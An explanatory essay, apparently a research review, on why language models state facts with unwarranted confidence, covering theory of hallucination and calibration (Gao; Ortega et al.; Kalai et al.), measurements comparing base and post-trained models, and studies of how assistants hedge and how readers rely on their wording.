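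Training would penalize a model for wording its answers more honestly. The penalty is −ln *p* per token, and we can treat the choice between a plain and a hedged opening as a single token. A model that opens plainly 90% of the time, as the human answers do, gets an average penalty of 0.33 for that choice. A model that hedges 90% of the time, as its ignorance would justify, gets 2.08. The penalty for the name itself is 2.30 in both cases, so it doesn't offset the higher penalty for hedging.

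The few hedges can also disappear when the program running the model always picks the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Since "It's" is more probable, every answer is then a plain statement.

### The author's knowledge is hidden from the model

The example depends on a difference between author and imitator that the text doesn't show: the authors knew the mayor's name before they started writing. Leo Gao's post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) makes this point about imitation in general. Behavior cloning means training a program to give the highest possible probability to what human demonstrators did, and Gao regards prompting GPT-3 to act as an agent as the same method on a larger scale. If *h* is the information that only the demonstrator has, the probability of an action or text *x* is

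$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing *x* from this sum gives the same results as first drawing a value of *h* at random and then acting like someone who had observed it. In the mayor example, *h* is the mayor's name, so the model in effect picks one of the ten council members and then writes like an author who knows that this person is mayor.

In Gao's example, a person with good common sense rarely needs to ask for information about everyday matters. A model that imitates this person will ask just as rarely, although it has less common sense and ought to ask more often. Developers could try to put everything the person knew into the prompt, but if they forget something, the model guesses without indicating that the information is missing.

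The error can also go the other way. A model that knows more than its demonstrators will ask for information it doesn't need or, in the mayor example, say "I think" in 10% of its answers about towns whose mayor it knows. Gao adds that the error can occur even when the model and the demonstrators have the same information. If a person is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model imitating them that is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely.

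Gao concludes that the training objective gives a model no incentive to be calibrated, in the sense of acting as confidently as its own knowledge justifies. This is compatible with the result that matching the true probabilities gives the lowest penalty, because that result is about predicting what an author will write. By that measure, 0.9 for "It's" and 0.1 for each name are both correct.

*Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (2017) had described the same effect earlier in robotics. In the paper, a robot learns to explore by imitating an expert program that can see the whole map. It proves that this amounts to drawing a possible map at random, according to what the robot has observed so far, and acting as if that map were real. It calls the imagined expert a "hallucinating oracle". For one of the robot's two tasks, this strategy is close to the best possible, presumably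 because each new observation corrects the next guess. A language model that answers a question about a mayor usually gets no such correction before someone reads the answer.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens after the guess. In its simplest case, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and a model learns from recordings of an expert who always knows where the prize is. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there, because the expert knew where it was.

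Then the model takes the expert's place. It picks box 1 at random and makes the same inference, so that it now gives a probability of 1 to finding the prize there, when the real chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model treats its own random choice as evidence about the world. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written with a "do", which carries no information about where the prize is:

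$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the mayor example, the model has just written "It's" and one of the ten names. In its training text, the name in a plain answer was always right. If the user now asks "Are you sure?", a pure imitator says yes, as an author who had known the name all along would. Gao's argument explains why the first answer is confident, and Ortega and colleagues' argument explains why the model may stand by it. Their correction would change only what the model writes after that answer, so a corrected model would still open a box at random but would then give the right odds.

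They also simulated a longer game with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine in 60% of rounds. In two of three runs, a model that treated its own past choices as evidence spent most of its 20 rounds on a bad machine. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs. With so few runs, the simulation only illustrates how an early random choice can reinforce itself.

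More text of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't include what the expert would have done after the model's own choice. Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert watch the model act and indicate the right action each time. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a learner that practises the task itself can match a better-informed expert over time. Pretraining doesn't include this practice, since the model only sees finished texts. The problem is smaller when the preceding text reveals most of what the author knew, and it disappears for facts that the model has learned as well as the author had.

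### Why error-free text still leads to errors

A model can also copy the wrong answers people post. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a base model should be expected to produce hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, even if every statement in its training text is true. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Some models never hallucinate, such as one that replies "I don't know" to everything or one that only repeats its training text, so the proof has to show why a model trained to match human writing as a whole is different.

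It does this by comparing two tasks, writing an answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid answers, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are wrong answers drawn evenly from all $|E|$ possible ones. The judge calls an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

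$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|V|$ is the number of valid answers. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability the model gives to all the answers it rates above the threshold and the probability of those answers in the training text.

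The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each one implies errors in the model's writing:

- It may call a wrong answer valid. Each wrong answer makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes this one with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.
- It may call a valid answer wrong, because the model gives it a low probability although people do write it. A calibrated model gives its low-rated answers the same total probability as the training text does. The valid answers among them can take up no more than $|V|/|E|$ of that total, since each has at most $1/|E|$. The model must spend the rest on wrong answers.

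Leaving hedges and abstentions aside, the unknown mayor has one right name and nine wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/9, or 0.11. The model gives every name a probability of 0.1, so when used to classify names, it rejects them all. It is correct about the wrong names and mistaken about the right one. Each group makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. The calibration gap is zero because no name is above the threshold. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/9 = 89%, and it is actually 90%.

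How often a model has to guess depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell words correctly in new sentences. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know one only if it has seen it. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen. If someone catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly is from a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday questions of the same sort will be about people whose birthday never appeared. The model has to guess these, and with 365 possible dates it will nearly always be wrong.

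The facts seen once are therefore mainly a gauge. A model may remember them perfectly and still make the predicted number of errors, because the errors fall on facts it has not seen at all. With sr for the share of training examples that give a fact seen only once, and $N$ for the number of examples, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

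The second term depends on the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question $c$, which is 364 for birthdays. If sr is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, a billion examples give a lower bound of 18.9%. With only a million examples, the bound drops to 7.7% because the third term is then large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about sr, so nobody can prove a much higher bound in this setting.

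The proof allows the training text to contain abstentions, which an earlier version in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) did not. Each question has its own fixed probability that an author answers it, and otherwise the author says "I don't know". According to the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, when the calibrated model gets a question it has never seen answered, it abstains exactly as often as authors do and otherwise picks an answer at random. The model in the mayor example behaves the same way, but with hedges instead of abstentions.

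If authors abstained on half of all mayor questions, the model would give a wrong name 45% of the time instead of 90%. But nine out of ten of the names it gave would still be wrong, and it would also say "I don't know" half the time about mayors it knows. Adding abstentions to the text this way reduces the number of errors, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain specifically on questions where it doesn't know the answer.

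The bound rests on the simplifying assumptions that each fact can be written in only one way, that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other, and that the questions put to the model resemble those in its training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that the last assumption is unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 bound also needed an assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts, without which the bound becomes meaningless once the text collection is large enough.

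The bound also requires a small $\delta$, which pretraining favors. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts human writing very poorly and has a large $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider such errors inevitable only for base models. They argue that the errors persist after post-training because of how benchmarks score answers.

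In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the predicted relationship. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely confirm it. Miao and Kearns also reduced false statements by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it put extra probability on facts it had learned well. But they found that the weight of each factor changed considerably with the model's type and size and with the data, so the formula does not reliably predict a particular model's error rate.

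Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain every kind of error. Language models are known for inventing references, yet few references should appear only once, because other texts usually mention a book or article many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model stores the facts poorly even though they appear often enough in its training data.

### Can imitation teach a model when to hedge?

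The mayor example assumes that authors hedge at the same rate whatever the question. Real authors hedge more on some topics than on others, and a model can learn these differences because it sees the question before it chooses its opening. Suppose authors hedge 5% of their answers about national capitals and 40% of those about small-town mayors, while the model is right about 95% of capitals and 10% of mayors. If it copies their hedging and answers 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

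| Questions | Hedged answers | Right when hedged | Plain answers | Right when plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 5 | 95% | 95 | 95% |
| Mayors | 40 | 10% | 60 | 10% |
| Both | 45 | 19% | 155 | 62% |

Across the two topics combined, the model's hedges now help predict its errors, even though it has only copied human answers. They don't help within either topic, and 38% of the unhedged statements are still wrong. Imitation can therefore teach a partial link between hedging and error, which is stronger the more closely the human writers' doubts match the gaps in the model's knowledge. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' proof, which allows the abstention rate to vary between questions.

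A model could also learn the habits of particular kinds of writers. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers who share features, such as a formal style, and use these groups to tell true statements from false ones. The paper gives evidence for this in language models and in an artificial setup. It studies truthfulness rather than hedging, but the same mechanism could let a model learn that careful writers hedge more, and on which questions they do so.

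Some evidence suggests that models learn how people use a marker rather than what it literally means. When Zhou and colleagues added percentages of certainty to prompts, models were consistently less accurate with "100%" than with "90%". Forum writers seldom use "100%" to claim complete certainty, which fits this result.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested directly whether base models hedge more on what they don't know, and found no sign that they do. It put 10 questions on familiar subjects and 20 on unfamiliar ones to GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019 with no training on human preferences, and drew 30 answers to each. Phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" and "perhaps" appeared in roughly 4% of answers in both groups. Models trained on Japanese and classical Chinese showed no significant increase in expressed doubt either. Yet the largest GPT-2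 model's token probabilities did distinguish real history from invented history, with much worse predictions on the invented passages.

The paper concludes that language modeling alone does not produce expressions of doubt that track knowledge, but its data don't support so broad a conclusion. Only about a dozen answers to the 10 familiar questions (4%) contained a phrase expressing doubt, too few to reveal a modest difference. GPT-2 is also far smaller and less capable than current base models, which may have learned finer distinctions between topics.

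Larger base models have an internal signal that could guide when they hedge. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and found patterns of internal activity in the base model that distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it can't. The same patterns work in the chat version. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern in the smallest chat model made it decline to answer almost every time, even about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern could make it invent an answer. Since the signal exists before post-training, a base model that fails to hedge may still be able to detect gaps in its knowledge. The text it imitates may do little to train it to use the signal.

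Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what kind of text would give it a reason. They took the base model Llama 2 7B and measured which trivia questions it could answer by drawing 12 responses to each. Then they trained three copies on the same kind of questions with different answers:

| Training answers | Behavior on unfamiliar questions |
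|---|---|
| Always the right answer | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, otherwise the right answer | Mostly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for randomly chosen questions, equally often | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar questions |

The last two copies saw "I don't know" equally often, but only one learned to say it at the right time. Although this experiment used a small set of chosen answers rather than pretraining text, it isolates the condition that the argument about topics depends on, which is that authors express doubt about the questions the model itself can't answer.

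Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the training data of real assistants for the source of their stated confidence. They asked models for the probability that an answer was right. For each case, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer and ten similar to the request for confidence. They then estimated which group had more influence on the stated probability by comparing how training on each text would change the model with how training on the model's own output would change it.

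For OLMo2-7B, a model with public training data, the texts about the subject mattered more in about 59% of the comparisons. For the larger OLMo2-13B, the figure was only about 44%, so texts that merely contained words like "confidence" tended to matter more, whatever their subject. Xia and colleagues warn that individual estimates of this kind are noisy. A text on the right subject also may not show how hard the question is, so even the smaller model's result is only weak evidence that its confidence reflects its knowledge.

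Human doubt probably matches the gaps in a model's knowledge best when a fact is obscure to everyone, such as the cause of a rare software fault. The match is probably worst for facts that a few people know very well. A resident of a small town has no reason to hedge when naming its mayor, but a model whose training data didn't include the name has an especially strong need to hedge.

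## How well do a base model's token probabilities match its accuracy?

The mayor example assumed that a base model gives each possible name a probability equal to its chance of being right. Tests on short questions suggest this is roughly true of most base models. When they give an answer a probability of 0.7, it is right about 70% of the time. The match is worse when a question comes in an unfamiliar format or when the model reasons at length before answering. Even a perfect match doesn't make the answers accurate, as the mayor example showed.

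### Measuring confidence on multiple-choice questions

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because one token, the letter of an option, stands for a whole answer. Researchers give the model a question with lettered options, end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probability of each letter as the next token. Other tokens get some probability too, so researchers may rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1, as in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026). They then group the answers by probability and calculate the expected calibration error.

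The model has to see the options before it answers. Otherwise, it would divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". With the probability split between these, no single figure would show how strongly the model favors Washington.

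*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 chose with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, the older GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. A user therefore can't infer much from a high token probability until someone has tested that model on similar questions.

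The size of the error also depends on which options the researchers count. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. For every question, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to one option and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three. The option it assigns 0.9 is correct 60 times.

| Options counted | Number | Average probability | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
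| The model's favorites | 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All the others | 300 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is 0.30 for the favorites alone. For all 400 options it is 100/400 × 0.30 + 300/400 × 0.10 = 0.15, half as large for the same model. Kadavath and colleagues calculate their error from the favorites, while OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 covers all four options, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

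### Why training should produce calibration

Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect good calibration from a base model. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, and call this set $A$. The model gives these answers a total probability of $\hat{p}(A)$, while they make up a share $p(A)$ of the training text. Now multiply the probability of every answer in $A$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The average training penalty changes by

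$$\Delta(s) = -\,p(A)\,\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(A)\bigr)$$

Setting $s = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and the slope of this expression there is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$. The absolute value of that slope is the calibration gap δ in the paper's bound on errors. If the gap isn't zero, moving $s$ slightly in one direction lowers the penalty.

Suppose the model gives the answers in $A$ a total probability of 0.9, but they make up only 60% of the text. The best factor is 1/6, which brings the total down to 0.6 and lowers the penalty by 0.31 per answer. As long as such a simple improvement is available, training has not finished. A well-trained base model should have little left to gain from it, so its calibration gap should be small.

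This argument covers only one threshold, so a model could be overconfident about some answers above the threshold and underconfident about others, as long as the total is right. Kalai and colleagues note that a small δ is therefore a weaker property than a small expected calibration error. The argument also assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training doesn't stop early.

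It also compares the model with its training text rather than with the truth, so the gap can be small even when the model gives a high probability to a misconception that most writers repeat. And a small gap on the training text doesn't guarantee a small gap on an exam whose questions look different.

Earlier work found that many image-recognition networks are overconfident, although developers train them with a similar penalty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference from language models to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the penalty on text held back from training and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image networks care more about the share of images labeled correctly, and they often continue training while the penalty on new images grows. The network then labels more images correctly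 but becomes too sure of its labels.

### Tests from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested four base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, along with MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and three other sets. The largest models were well calibrated when the answer options were lettered, even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG-bench tasks, however, the researchers found no noticeable link between accuracy and calibration.

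The format of the question made a large difference, even for the largest model:

| What the model had to judge | Calibration of the largest model |
|---|---|
| Lettered options | Good, and better with solved examples |
| The same, with the last option replaced by "none of the above" | Much worse |
| Whether one proposed answer is true or false | Good, but overconfident near 0 and 1 |
| Whether its own answer is true or false, without solved examples | Poor, with most probabilities near 0.5 |
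| Whether its own answer is true or false, with solved examples | Fairly good |

In the ordinary format, the model only has to weigh the options against each other, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge that every other option is wrong. If the right answers in MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters, the new option should be right about a quarter of the time, but the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. Accuracy also fell sharply, and twenty solved examples did not help. Choosing "none of the above" makes a claim about the listed answers, so it isn't an abstention. But this result means that a base model can be well calibrated among the answers it is given and still be poor at recognizing that all of them are wrong.

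OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared one model before and after post-training on part of MMLU. Its chart gives an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model, about ten times as much. The chart covers all four options for each question, so the post-trained model's gap between confidence and accuracy on the answers it favored was probably larger than 0.074, perhaps about twice as large if the example above is a guide. OpenAI also found that the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a set of professional and academic exams, so calibration fell without a drop in knowledge.

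The GPT-4 result became a common reference point, but it comes from a single model, and OpenAI disclosed neither its size nor its training method. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen poor calibration in an assistant that they made from their own base models with human preferences. In their case, a simple correction largely repaired it. They raised each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaled the results:

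$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. Kadavath and colleagues used $T = 2.5$, which changes a probability of 0.97 for one option and 0.01 for each of the other three to 0.68 and 0.11. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Since a single temperature worked on three tests, post-training had apparently exaggerated the base model's confidence without destroying the information in it. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that this correction can't undo.

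*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) repeated the comparison on MMLU with six models that anyone can download, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. It ran each base model with a plain prompt, then ran the post-trained version both with the same prompt and in the chat format that users normally see, to separate the effect of the training from that of the format. The post-trained models were more accurate than the base models but worse calibrated. The pattern that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 also appears in these newer models from three other developers.

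### Free-form answers

Most questions to a language model don't come with options, and the model can word the same answer in many ways. Researchers can still measure its confidence by drawing many answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, did this in four steps:

1. They gave the model five solved examples and a new question, and drew 50 answers at random according to the model's own probabilities.
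2. They reduced each answer to its core. For most mathematics answers, a simple program extracted the final result. For other answers, a second language model picked out a short answer and grouped those that meant the same.
3. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right.
4. They compared confidence with accuracy over all questions in the set.

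Suppose 20 of the 50 answers are "Nouakchott", 15 are "It's Nouakchott" and 15 are "Nouadhibou". No single wording makes up more than 40% of the answers, but the model's confidence in Nouakchott is 70%. In symbols, the probability of a meaning $k$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts $z$ that express it:

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z) = k} p(z)$$

Here $B$ is the rule that assigns each text to a meaning.

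The grouping usually ignores how sure an answer sounds. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) explicitly instructed the model that grouped the answers to disregard strengtheners and hedges, so "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter" count as the same answer. A model could hedge in all 50 answers or in none of them and get the same confidence score. Good calibration over meanings therefore doesn't show that the wording of the answers is well calibrated.

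Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and from Google. They used two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, and asked for answers in a single word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with the reasoning written out first.

| Model and style of answer | Result |
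|---|---|
| Base model, word or phrase | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base model, full sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base model, reasoning first | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Post-trained model, any style | Often poorly calibrated, usually overconfident |

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why training on single tokens can produce calibration over whole answers by extending the idea behind Kalai and colleagues' argument. They allow probabilities to be adjusted by a different factor at each level of confidence, rather than by one factor for all answers above a threshold. Suppose a model's confidence in its most likely answer is $c$, and such answers are right a fraction $a$ of the time. If we multiply the probabilities of all wordings of that answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale, the slope of the penalty at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. The model is therefore calibrated, meaning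 that $c$ equals $a$ at every level of confidence, if and only if no such adjustment can lower the penalty.

They proved this equivalence, but the rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, even the small ones. For example, if a model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best adjustment lowers the penalty by only 0.02 per answer. Experimental results for base models suggest that training mostly does pick up gains of this size.

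The explanation also requires the model to predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. Otherwise it can't make the adjustment while writing one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added a small number of trainable parameters to each model and trained it to predict the distribution of its own answers, right or wrong, directly from the question. Models that learned to do this well also tended to be well calibrated.

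### A bias in counting samples

The share of samples in the largest group tends to overstate the model's confidence, especially when no answer is clearly the most likely. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, attribute this to using the same samples both to choose the answer and to measure its share. By chance, some answers appear more often than their probabilities imply, and the most common answer is likely to be one of them.

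The model in the mayor example gives ten names a probability of 0.1 each. If a researcher draws ten answers, the most frequent name will make up about 27% of them on average, or about 17% if the researcher draws 50. Since the most frequent name is right only 10% of the time, the model will seem overconfident even though its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. In the mayor example, this gives 10% on average, which is the correct value. When one answer is only slightly more probable than the rest, a different answer may be the most common in the first batch, and the measured confidence will then be somewhat lower than the model's real top probability. Both errors shrink as the number of samples grows, and both are very small when one answer is much more probable than the rest.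 Wang and colleagues tested their method on commercial assistants rather than base models. The bias they describe would make base models look more confident than they are, so it can't by itself explain why so many of them appear well calibrated on factual questions where they have little relevant information.

### Where calibration breaks down

Even a model trained to predict its own accuracy can be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues gave their models an extra output and trained it to predict the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, the larger models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming, the predictions were often poorly calibrated, mostly because they were too low. Training on examples from those tasks improved them.

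Long reasoning can also make a base model's confidence a poor match for its accuracy. When the model works through a mathematics problem step by step, it usually can't tell at the start which result it will reach, so the condition in Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation isn't met. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right number and the other 20 are spread over several wrong numbers. The model's confidence in its most frequent answer is only 60%, even though that answer is right. On a set of school mathematics problems, the most frequent answer was right almost every time, although its share was often well below 100%. The same base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject doesn't explain the mismatch.

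For models that reason before choosing a letter, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* measures confidence by the probability of the final letter. The reasoning has usually settled on an option by then, so this probability may show little more than that the model is repeating its own conclusion. Repeated sampling can also reveal that another attempt would have reached a different conclusion.

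Small models are worse calibrated on some tests but not on others. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration clearly improved with model size on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for free-form answers, where even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The results may differ because lettered questions also require models to link each letter to its option, which small models may not have learned to do well. If so, the early multiple-choice results partly reflected how familiar the models were with exam formats.

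Popular misconceptions are another likely weak point. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, because they aren't representative of the training text. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on the same set when the prompt listed the answer options. Listing the right answer next to the misconception may be enough to correct the probabilities, but a user who asks an open question doesn't list any options.

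Good calibration on short answers doesn't guarantee good calibration on long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measures a different kind of calibration by comparing how unpredictable a model's own text is with how well the model predicts human text. By this measure, post-training reduced the error in most of the model families tested, whereas it worsens calibration on multiple-choice questions. The exception was Llama 3, where the researchers suspected a technical fault. Base models are therefore better calibrated than assistants only in some senses, including how well their confidence matches their accuracy on short answers.

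Rare facts mainly reduce a base model's accuracy, and the model can still be well calibrated on them. Nakkiran and colleagues' test sets included SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models. Base models were generally well calibrated on SimpleQA too, with low confidence where their accuracy was low. This fits Kalai and colleagues' proof that even a calibrated base model makes errors on facts it hasn't learned.

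Calibration is also measured over many answers, so it guarantees nothing about any one of them. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can give the same wrong answer to a question every time. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to improve the calibration of assistants, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that can still be wrong. A user would have to ask the same question dozens of times and count how often each name appeared to discover that a model gave a mayor's name only a 10% chance.

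## How often do language models hedge or abstain?

In 2023, leading assistants rarely indicated how sure they were unless the prompt told them to. Models from 2026 probably hedge more often, but in a test of five of them, three quarters of the wrong answers still contained no hedge. Models now differ widely in how often they abstain. In one 2026 test, some almost never abstained, while another abstained on most questions.

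### What assistants wrote in 2023

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al.) tested nine assistants on 284 MMLU exam questions between June and November 2023. The assistants were three OpenAI models (including GPT-4), three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Each assistant answered every question with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 answers. One prompt contained little more than the question and its four options. Of the others, 8 asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked the model to express how certain it was, and 16 asked for both.

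With the bare prompt, only 5% of answers contained any epistemic marker. The share rose to 16% when the prompt asked for reasoning and to about 65% when it asked for certainty. The 5% comes from a single prompt and a format that encourages a one-letter reply, so the rate in ordinary conversation may have been higher.

When the models used markers, they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Across the 48 longer prompts, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a hedge. Many of the remaining markers fell in between, such as "I'm fairly certain". In Stack Exchange answers, hedges are about four times as common as strengtheners, even though nobody asks forum writers to state their certainty.

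The markers partly tracked accuracy. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. But a user who trusted every answer with a strengthener would have accepted a wrong one almost half the time.

Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. Claude 2 used them more evenly, while the smallest Llama 2 model and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Claude, hedged more. Sampling words more randomly did not remove the general tendency toward strengtheners, which Zhou and colleagues trace to post-training.

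### How readers interpret the wording

The lack of markers matters because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin. The participants had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later, without seeing which city Marvin named.

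People relied on 86% of plain statements and 89% of strengtheners, but only about 10% of hedges. Reliance varied widely between individual phrases, from 88% for "I'm sure it's" to 64% for "I believe it's" and 4% for "I don't know, maybe it's". The most common hedge in forum answers is "I think". If readers treat it much as they treat "I believe", they would often rely on the answer even when the writer is in doubt.

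Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's whole answer and then learned whether they had been right to rely on it. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and got nothing for looking the answer up instead. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so people could score well only by paying attention to the wording.

In the first group, strengtheners always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. The participants made the right decision in 97% of rounds. In the second group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but contained a strengthener. These participants made the right decision in 76% of the first 20 rounds and in only 86% of the last 30, when Marvin's wording was reliable again.

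The third group saw five correct but hedged answers among the first 20. Their early decisions were even worse, at 66%, but they reached 98% in later rounds. Early overconfidence therefore did more lasting damage than early underconfidence. But the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't taking the task seriously.

### Unprompted hedging in 2026

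In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models that anyone can download, all newer than those in the 2023 tests. They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, once complete and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They told the models to answer accurately and concisely and didn't mention confidence. Two of the researchers then coded the wording of the answers by hand.

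| Question | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8% | 22% |
| Key detail missing | 16% | 27% |

Based on these figures, the models hedged about 14% of their answers to complete questions, well above the 5% of answers with any marker in 2023. The 14% is probably an undercount, because the coders grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. But part of the increase may come from the format, since these questions mostly called for a short written answer rather than a multiple-choice letter.

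Coding hedges by hand also involves judgment. The two coders at first agreed only moderately on which answers were hedged, then reached full agreement after rereading their definitions and rescoring the answers.

The models abstained on complete questions only 12 out of 710 times, mostly when the question referred to answer options the researchers had left out. Yet 39% of their answers were wrong. When a key detail was missing, they asked for it or declined to answer 34% of the time. They were therefore much more likely to hold back when a question was visibly incomplete than when they didn't know the answer.

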